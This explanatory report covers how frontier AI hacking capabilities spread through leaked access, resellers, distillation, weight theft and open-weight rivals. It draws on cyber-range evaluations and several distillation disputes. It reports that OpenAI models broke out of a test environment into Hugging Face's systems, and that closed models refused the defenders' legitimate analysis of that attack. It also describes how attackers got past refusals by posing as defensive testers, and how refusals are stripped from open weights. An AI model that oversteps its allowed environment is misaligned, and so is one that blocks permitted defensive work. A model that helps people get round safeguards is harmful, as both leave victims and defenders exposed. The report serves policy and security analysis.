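# Cloned and leaked frontier AI hacking capabilities: who gets them, who is cut off, and who bears the harm

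## What does it mean for an AI hacking capability to leave its vendor's control?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. They write software well, and the same skill helps them attack it, since a model that can repair a program can also search one for weaknesses. A model's vendor is the company that developed it and controls access to it. Vendors mostly keep frontier models on their own computers and give customers access through a service, which lets the vendors monitor use, block some requests and close accounts.

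That protection covers only one company's service, not a stolen copy of the model or a rival model of similar skill that anyone can download. When people can get the same hacking ability elsewhere, some attackers can use it unsupervised, and some defenders gain access that nobody can revoke.

### What the models can do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists. AI models now find such flaws unaided. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites Anthropic's own account that an early version of its strongest model found critical flaws in all the major browsers and operating systems.

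A single exploit is rarely enough to complete an attack, though. Real attacks take dozens of steps, as the intruder breaks into one machine, explores the network, steals a login, moves to the next machine and repeats the process. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how much of this a model can do alone. One range involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

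Later the same year, two OpenAI models completed Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate parts (corporate, management and research), signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that looks for intruders. The model starts on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login. Its goal is to get the stored, scrambled password of the administrator account in the research part, which gives control of the Windows machines there. The model is given only this goal, and the designers planted no route to it.

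GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

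It is less clear how far this result applies to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human team was watching the network, and one of Windows' protections for stored logins was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into any outward-facing machine, so the test gives little evidence of how they would get in from outside. On the other hand, AISI thinks the models could do better with a bigger budget or a human steering them.

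Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the test in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He did not think it proved that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some share of UK company networks as they are. This fits with an earlier outside test of GPT-6 Astra, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the testing company Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but had no success against fully hardened targets. Very well-secured systems can probably still withstand such attacks, but ordinary ones may not.

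### Closed and open-weight models

Whether a vendor can do anything about misuse depends on who holds the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. The vendor of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the vendor's service. The weights of an open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone. In the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he says, and others let you take the helper home.

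The measures a vendor uses to limit misuse are its safeguards. While it alone controls access, it can do five things:

1. Monitor use. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, because the group was running the campaign on Anthropic's own coding agent.
2. Filter requests and answers, usually with a second, smaller program that blocks whatever looks like an attack.
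3. Ban accounts, or restrict them. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can make the model refuse more for users it has flagged as high risk.
4. Update the safeguards when someone finds a way round them.
5. Withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with its two most advanced models in June 2026.

None of the five options works once the weights are on someone else's computer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the vendor loses these options permanently after an open-weight release. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that stays in the weights, but people who hold them can often undo it easily. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions with their refusals removed.

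The five controls were never fully secure, as the 2025 spying campaign showed. Its operators got past the refusals by passing the work off as defensive testing, and the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Because Anthropic controlled the model, it had the chance to notice the campaign and then act. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no vendor would have had that chance.

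A vendor can also lose control of a capability without its weights leaking, because its controls apply only to its own model and other models can acquire the same skill. Someone may train a new model on the old one's outputs until it has similar abilities, which is called distillation. Or a rival may develop a similar model independently and publish it. With resold access, where people use a closed model through an intermediary the vendor has not authorised, the vendor loses only some control. It still runs the model and can close the account, but it doesn't know who is behind the requests.

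Where a model came from matters little to the person using it. Any model good enough for that person's purpose is a substitute, and an attacker who only needs to exploit old vulnerabilities can use a fairly modest one. For open-weight models, a rough measure of how long substitutes take to appear is the lag, the time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated the lag for hacking skills at four to seven months.

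### Who is cut off

Someone who is "cut off" is without the vendor's monitoring, updates, help or permission to use its model. Some people choose this and others have it imposed on them. The term covers at least three groups with very different interests.

Attackers are drawn to models that no vendor can monitor because nobody reads their requests and they have no account to lose. Most of them will not build their own models. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it almost certain that most threat groups, outside the most capable states, would focus on using or repurposing commercial and open-source models.

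Lawful users who run a copy or an open-weight model with no vendor behind it are cut off from vendor support. Many have good reasons to run one. A hospital can keep patient data in the building, a researcher can study how the model works internally, and a small firm pays only for the computing. AISI, though wary of the risks, also counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or discontinue the model. But these users take on work that a vendor would otherwise share. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits.

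They also can't count on repairs. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, got an earlier Kimi model to drop its restrictions and told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Even if Moonshot had fixed the model promptly, the fix would have reached only people who downloaded it again.

Defenders are cut off when a vendor or a government refuses them access, which can happen by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack code, the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude, blocked the work because it looked like an attack. The investigators lawfully used open-weight models instead, with no vendor overseeing their use.

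Governments and vendors can also refuse access as a matter of policy. The June 2026 withdrawal followed a US order that required a licence before any foreign person could use the two models, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for most countries access to frontier models is now a privilege that another state can revoke. Vendors also choose who gets access first. They may give a capability to selected defenders before it spreads more widely, and everyone else has to wait during this period, called a defender-first window.

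In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Hugging Face's experience supports that argument. It is less relevant to another argument for open weights, that they make safeguards easier to develop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

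Another group of people may never have used an AI model, and their trouble began with a different vendor. Makers of operating systems, routers and industrial equipment eventually end support for a product, meaning they issue no more security fixes for it, but owners often keep it running. In energy and manufacturing, the equipment may be decades old, hard to patch and never meant to be connected to the internet.

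When someone finds a flaw in a supported product, the vendor can race to fix it before attackers exploit it, but a flaw in an unsupported product stays open for as long as the machine runs, which makes it in effect a permanent zero-day. Cheap automated searching for flaws hurts the owners of unsupported products most, and it doesn't need a very advanced model. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the weaknesses in the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has recorded since September 2026 were not new. The attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

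### One capability, six months apart

In an invented example, a vendor finishes a model in January that can find 100 serious, unnoticed vulnerabilities. Eighty are in common products that their makers still support, and 20 are in a line of industrial gateways that is no longer supported. Six months later, another company publishes an open-weight model that can find the same 100. Six months is within the lag AISI measured, and on similar reasoning the NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

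From January to March, only the vendor and its chosen partners, a large bank and the makers of the common products, have the model. The partners gain most because they can search for flaws with it while attackers cannot. A hospital abroad has no access because the vendor's government has not cleared its security team, but it benefits from each fix it installs. A water company that runs the old gateways gets no benefit, because nobody is left to write fixes for them. Criminals gain little so far, although each published fix gives a careful reader a hint about where the flaw was.

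In April the vendor opens the model to paying customers, with safeguards on, but the hospital still has no access. A consultancy that tests the security of its clients' networks now works faster, though it complains when the filters refuse a legitimate job. A criminal group signs up under false names. Some of its requests get through before the vendor spots a pattern and closes the accounts. The group starts again with new accounts, but this takes time, and every attempt leaves evidence.

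The open-weight model is released in July. By then, the makers have fixed 60 of the 80 flaws in supported products. The vendor still controls its own model but no longer controls the capability, and users it bans now usually switch to the open-weight model. The criminal group gains the most because it can search for flaws without an account. The hospital also gains, because it can search its own systems for the first time, six months after the bank could. The consultancy gets a tool that no one can withdraw, and becomes responsible for keeping that tool within the limits its clients agreed to.

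Each potential victim's exposure in July depends on which flaws it has fixed. Suppose they all run the same supported products. The bank and the hospital have installed every fix and face the 20 flaws still open. A firm that installed no fixes faces all 80. The water company faces those 20 plus the 20 in its gateways, even if it has also installed every fix.

The calculations make the head start look more valuable by assuming that the second model finds the same flaws as the first. If it finds different ones, the repairs made in the spring protect people less, and the bank loses part of its advantage.

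By December the makers have fixed the last 20 flaws in supported products. The bank and the hospital have no unpatched flaws left, and neither does the slow firm if it has installed its updates. The water company still has 20, and will still have them a year later. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC advises owners to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

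## By what routes do these capabilities reach outsiders?

Outsiders can get a frontier model's abilities by five routes. Some give them only access to the vendor's model, which ends when the vendor notices and closes the account, while others give them a model that no vendor can shut off.

| Route | What the outsider gets | What the vendor can still see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Use of the real model | Sees the requests and can end the access, once it knows |
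| Resold access | Use of the real model | Sees the requests but not who sent them; can close accounts, which the reseller replaces |
| Distillation | A different model with similar behaviour | Sees the requests while the copying goes on; nothing afterwards |
| Theft of weights | The model itself | Perhaps the break-in; nothing afterwards |
| A rival's own development and open release | A comparable model, weights included | Nothing |

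### Unauthorised access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that defenders would have it first. Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders were using it on the day of the announcement, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They belonged to a private chat group, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave them a way in. They then guessed where Anthropic kept the model, helped by information about the company's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

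Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a possible breach of Mythos. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the access came through the systems of an outside firm that helps Anthropic develop its models, and the company had so far found no breach beyond those systems.

The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out as soon as it found them. They were hard to find because they had reportedly launched no cyberattacks and, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, kept to simple jobs such as making websites so that Anthropic would not notice. Monitoring that looks for attacks would detect little in such use. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

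David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because about 40 companies had the model and, by his estimate, thousands of their staff could probably reach it. A rough calculation supports him. If 3,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that nobody would do so is only about 5 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got to the model, but that is a guess. The episode shows that Anthropic's access controls were loose, but not who else got past them.

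### Resold access

Other people pay for unauthorised use. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, citing national security, or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Resellers serve the customers it turns away, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how they work. A reseller controls many accounts opened under false pretences, some with the vendor and some with cloud companies that also offer the model. It passes a customer's request through one of these accounts and sends back the answer. When the vendor bans an account, the reseller replaces it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

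The vendor's filters still apply to every request, but the vendor can't tell which requests come from the same person, because the reseller mixes its customers' traffic together. Banning an account therefore doesn't remove the customer who misused it, whose next request arrives through a different account, perhaps alongside other customers' harmless requests.

Some resellers sell stolen access instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a Google report on a criminal group that plants malicious code in free software packages, collects victims' login details for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Google also found a server on which attackers were sorting more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services. Stolen logins are harder for a vendor to spot than false accounts because they belong to real customers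 with ordinary histories.

Not everyone who buys resold access is an attacker. Anthropic found unrelated customers' requests mixed in with the traffic it was investigating, and many of those customers may be programmers in a country the vendor won't serve. They are breaking the vendor's terms, but their use may be harmless. Like the defenders whom a government refuses access, they are cut off because of where they are.

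### How distillation copies an ability

Some of the resellers' biggest customers are developers who want to distil the stronger models they buy access to. To do this, a developer sends a model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model on them.

A language model learns by adjusting its weights to make the text in its training examples more probable. If *x* is a question, *y* is the stronger model's answer, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the weaker model gives to that answer, training lowers the average of −log *p*(*y*|*x*) over all the saved pairs. For each pair, this quantity is large when the probability is low and close to zero when the probability is near 1. As the average falls, the weaker model comes to answer such questions much as the stronger one would. It never receives the stronger model's weights, and its own may differ in number and arrangement.

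Besides saved answers, a distiller can collect material for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Much recent training relies on this method, which needs many tasks and a way to score the attempts. Anthropic saw distillers use Claude for both, asking it to produce tasks by the tens of thousands and to grade answers against a marking scheme. A model trained this way is no longer just imitating the saved answers, and may in principle find solutions that none of them contain.

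Distillation need not copy the original model's safeguards. The average in the formula covers only the questions the distiller chose to ask. If those are programming problems, training makes the new model better at programming but doesn't teach it how to respond to a request to break into a hospital's network. The new model learns to refuse only if its examples include refusals. Distillation can't copy filters, monitoring and account bans, because they are part of the vendor's service, not the model's answers.

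Anthropic reasonably concludes that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections, but the new developer can add limits of its own, and some do. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, using Claude to write inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid topics censored in China. A distilled model's restrictions can therefore be firm, but its new developer chooses them and may not prioritize preventing cyberattacks abroad.

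Distillation is also an ordinary, legitimate technique that vendors routinely use to turn their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director and one of the main accusers of the Chinese companies, defends that use. Chinese companies are also not the only ones to try it on other people's models. Google reported in February 2026 that it had seen frequent attempts by researchers and by private companies all over the world to extract its models' abilities. The disputed cases differ from the accepted ones in whose model it is, whether its owner agreed, and how the copier got access.

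### The campaigns Anthropic described

Just Security notes that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar complaint, saying that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

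Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1 per cent of the total. These counts include only exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected.

Sixteen million exchanges spread evenly over 24,000 accounts comes to fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could also reach. The individual requests looked harmless. The campaigns stood out because near-identical requests arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic worked out who was behind the campaigns from network addresses, shared payment methods and other details attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case these details matched the public profiles of senior staff, and in DeepSeek's they led to particular researchers. Anthropic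 has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. This suggests that distillers can target a vendor's newest model almost immediately, although they still need time to train on what they collect.

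According to Anthropic, DeepSeek sought reasoning skills, while MiniMax and Moonshot sought coding and tool use. Moonshot also sought computer vision and data analysis. None of these skills is hacking itself, but coding and tool use matter a good deal for it, because a model attacking a network spends most of its time running programs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Distilling these skills may therefore produce a model that is better at hacking, even if the distiller never mentions an attack.

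### The September advisory and the Chinese replies

In April 2026 Kratsios wrote in a White House memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He warned that these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

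The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, the American agencies for electronic intelligence, civilian cyber defence and federal policing. It accuses six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies build models. They also dismiss DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model, because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from others.

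The agencies described the same trade in resold access that Anthropic had, and called the resellers "transfer stations". They said that some requests go through companies that offer many models over a single connection and automatically hide details of the user, and that distillers switch to another route when a vendor blocks one. They advised vendors to watch for unusual patterns of use, share their findings and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and never know. That could do more harm than an open refusal to someone who uses a model to check software for flaws.

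Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and link it to two models, including R1, which came out in early 2025. Yet their list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. Perhaps the data went into later versions, or the dates are wrong. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes a small model that OpenAI publishes with open weights. These problems don't clear the companies, but they are a reason not to treat every claim in the advisory as established.

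The agencies were also cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers' own reports show they distill Chinese models extensively, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It also called the geographical restrictions in American companies' terms of use unfair. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests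 for comment.

The ministry has a point about double standards. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing the American vendors, saying the companies trained on their work without permission. But the ministry did not address the false accounts or the resellers, which are the most concrete part of the charge. It mostly argues that the practice is normal, which does not rule out a breach of contract.

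### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most contested case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. Moonshot did not respond, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

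*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers questioned the claim, pointing to the lack of published evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV argued that K3 was already in internal testing by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available for long enough to distil.

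There is some evidence on the other side. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a notable share of them, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by Claude. Moonshot could have collected that text without querying Claude, since Claude's answers are all over the internet. The finding also doesn't show which Claude model the text came from.

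The timing objection also applies only to Fable. The agencies later listed 18 American models that they believe Moonshot drew on, including several older versions of Claude. K3 could contain a good deal from those versions even if Fable came too late to matter much. Moonshot may also have kept training K3 between the internal tests and the release. K3 probably owes something to Claude, but nobody outside Moonshot can say how much.

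### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights would give a thief far more than distilling it, because the thief would have the full model and all its capabilities. Distillation produces an imitation that is good at whatever the copier asked the original about.

No company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights by early December 2026, but there were publicly reported break-ins at the leading companies that stopped short of the weights. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) counts three security cases in three months. In July, three researchers from a small company, Hacktron AI, got into OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI use, and collected a $6,500 reward for reporting it. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The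 same month, a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic and read meeting transcripts, salary data and staff messages.

Cathedral got in through Anthropic's sales and personnel software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, its human researchers tried for a few days without success before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its source code or weights, that its own monitoring had noticed some of the activity, and that it had cut off the access the same day. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells AI security and gains from an alarming report, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

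Infobae describes each AI company as effectively two companies, one that closely guards the models and another that runs payroll and chats on the same tools as any other firm. All three cases involved only the second. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' security, but nobody in these cases is known to have tried very hard to reach them. Finding ways in is also getting cheaper as the models improve. Hacktron's researchers used ordinary subscriptions to Claude and to OpenAI's coding tool, so people are now using the vendors' own products to find holes in the vendors' defences.

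Google's September report described attackers who stole companies' AI models, code and research and threatened to publish them unless the companies paid. SecurityBrief mentions a healthcare company that lost a model and drug research. These were private models built for particular businesses, not frontier models, but the same extortion would work just as well on a frontier vendor. Google also said that a range of attackers, including state-backed spies, had increasingly gone after AI models and research in the second quarter of 2026. In February, it had reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups.

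The lack of a confirmed theft is limited evidence that none has happened. Extortionists would probably reveal a theft, because they have to announce what they hold to get paid. A spy agency would gain most by staying silent, and a vendor might not know about a theft or might prefer not to disclose it. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, urged vendors to start investing in protecting model weights against a range of thieves, because security good enough for much more capable models would take years to build.

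### Rivals' own development

When a rival independently develops a model with the same capabilities, the vendor may not learn of it until its public release. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged its hacking ability to be on par with that of a Claude model from February. Kimi K3 followed within five weeks, in July. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the full weights under a restrictive licence. The licence won't stop criminal groups from using the model, though it may restrain companies.

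The developer of an open-weight model can withhold the weights only until it publishes them. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

It is hard to tell a rival's own work from copying. GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models in two companies' security tests, and researchers at one of the companies, Graphistry, suggested that it might be an illegal distillation, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.3 improved at coding and hacking through further training of the same underlying model. That improvement could come from the developer's own work or from copying, because further training is also when a developer would normally feed in another model's answers. Improvement can also come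 from purchased data, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* observes that many AI companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind.

Nobody has published evidence of how much of any rival's hacking skill came from copying. The agencies list what they believe DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun took, from software engineering and mathematics to creative writing, but they don't mention hacking. A distiller would also have trouble collecting hacking answers directly, because the filters on closed models block many such requests. Copying more plausibly helps indirectly, by improving general skill at coding and tool use, which a competent developer can also train for itself.

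A fair test of how much copying contributes would be to train the same model with and without the copied material and compare how well the two versions attack a simulated network. Only the accused companies have what they need to run this test. The result would also matter to the vendors, because the more of the skill that comes from copying, the more closing down the resellers would slow their rivals.

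## How close do the copies and rival open models come to the originals?

Most published estimates put the best open-weight models in 2026 about four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap was smallest in finding flaws and larger in long attacks. The tests measure what a model can do regardless of how it was trained, so they cover both copies and models that rivals developed themselves.

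### How testers measure a lag

The simplest way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to find the closed model that did about as well on the same tasks and count the time between their release dates.

Testers who want one figure from many tests have to combine the scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out a way to do this with item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out pupils' ability and exam questions' difficulty from the same answers. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of success is

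*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit its whole table of results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points higher would succeed at the same task about ten times in eleven.

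The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. If open models are good at spotting flaws but poor at exploiting them, their score depends on how many tasks of each kind the tester included.

Other researchers measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The safety research firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm found that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

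### The first public estimate

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months rests on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography, attacking websites or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and eight need an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the strongest closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

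The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking in its time. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, and the published range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro.

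AISI gives the network result less weight, partly because it has only a few such ranges. A stalled run is also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, perhaps because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track during a long task.

AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 showed a lag of six to ten months. The gap then narrowed by two or three months in about a year.

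The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Someone who runs the weights on rented computers may pay more or less.

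### Kimi K3 and the question of a distillation gap

In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used The Last Ones again, along with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. A model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can, earning marks for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program, to reading and changing protected memory, to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run code of their choosing.

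| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The closed models' ExploitBench average and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed six or seven in ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent, but its one success shows that an open-weight model could finish the attack about three months after the first closed model did. K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, where it scored below Claude Opus 4.8's 38 per cent. CAISI had earlier scored Mythos Preview at 57 per cent.

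The institutes switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer, or an attacker with a false account, would have to get past those filters, so the gap between what they could get from K3 and from a closed model was probably smaller than the gap in these scores.

K3 did well on general tests but was much weaker at exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, since Anthropic's filters would have kept most answers about advanced attacks out of any training data taken from Claude.

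This is only a hypothesis. A developer that had never distilled anything could get the same pattern by spending little effort on hacking. The other Chinese models don't fit the hypothesis well either. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) uses GLM-5.1's hacking ability as its example against the idea that copies are always inferior. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. It matched a closed model from February in hacking and one from December in general ability. If the American agencies are right that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, also distilled, copying did not leave its models especially weak at hacking.

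A developer can also close such a gap with its own training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments. This kind of practice suits exploit writing because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 came out in August, about two months after GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own figures, in Abdullahi's report, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, by 84.5 to 83.8 per cent, but well behind on ExploitBench, by 54.4 to 78.0 per cent.

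That 54.4 is close to the 57 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found the two models close together. They warned that models that match Mythos Preview's ability to build complete exploits unaided "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced that model.

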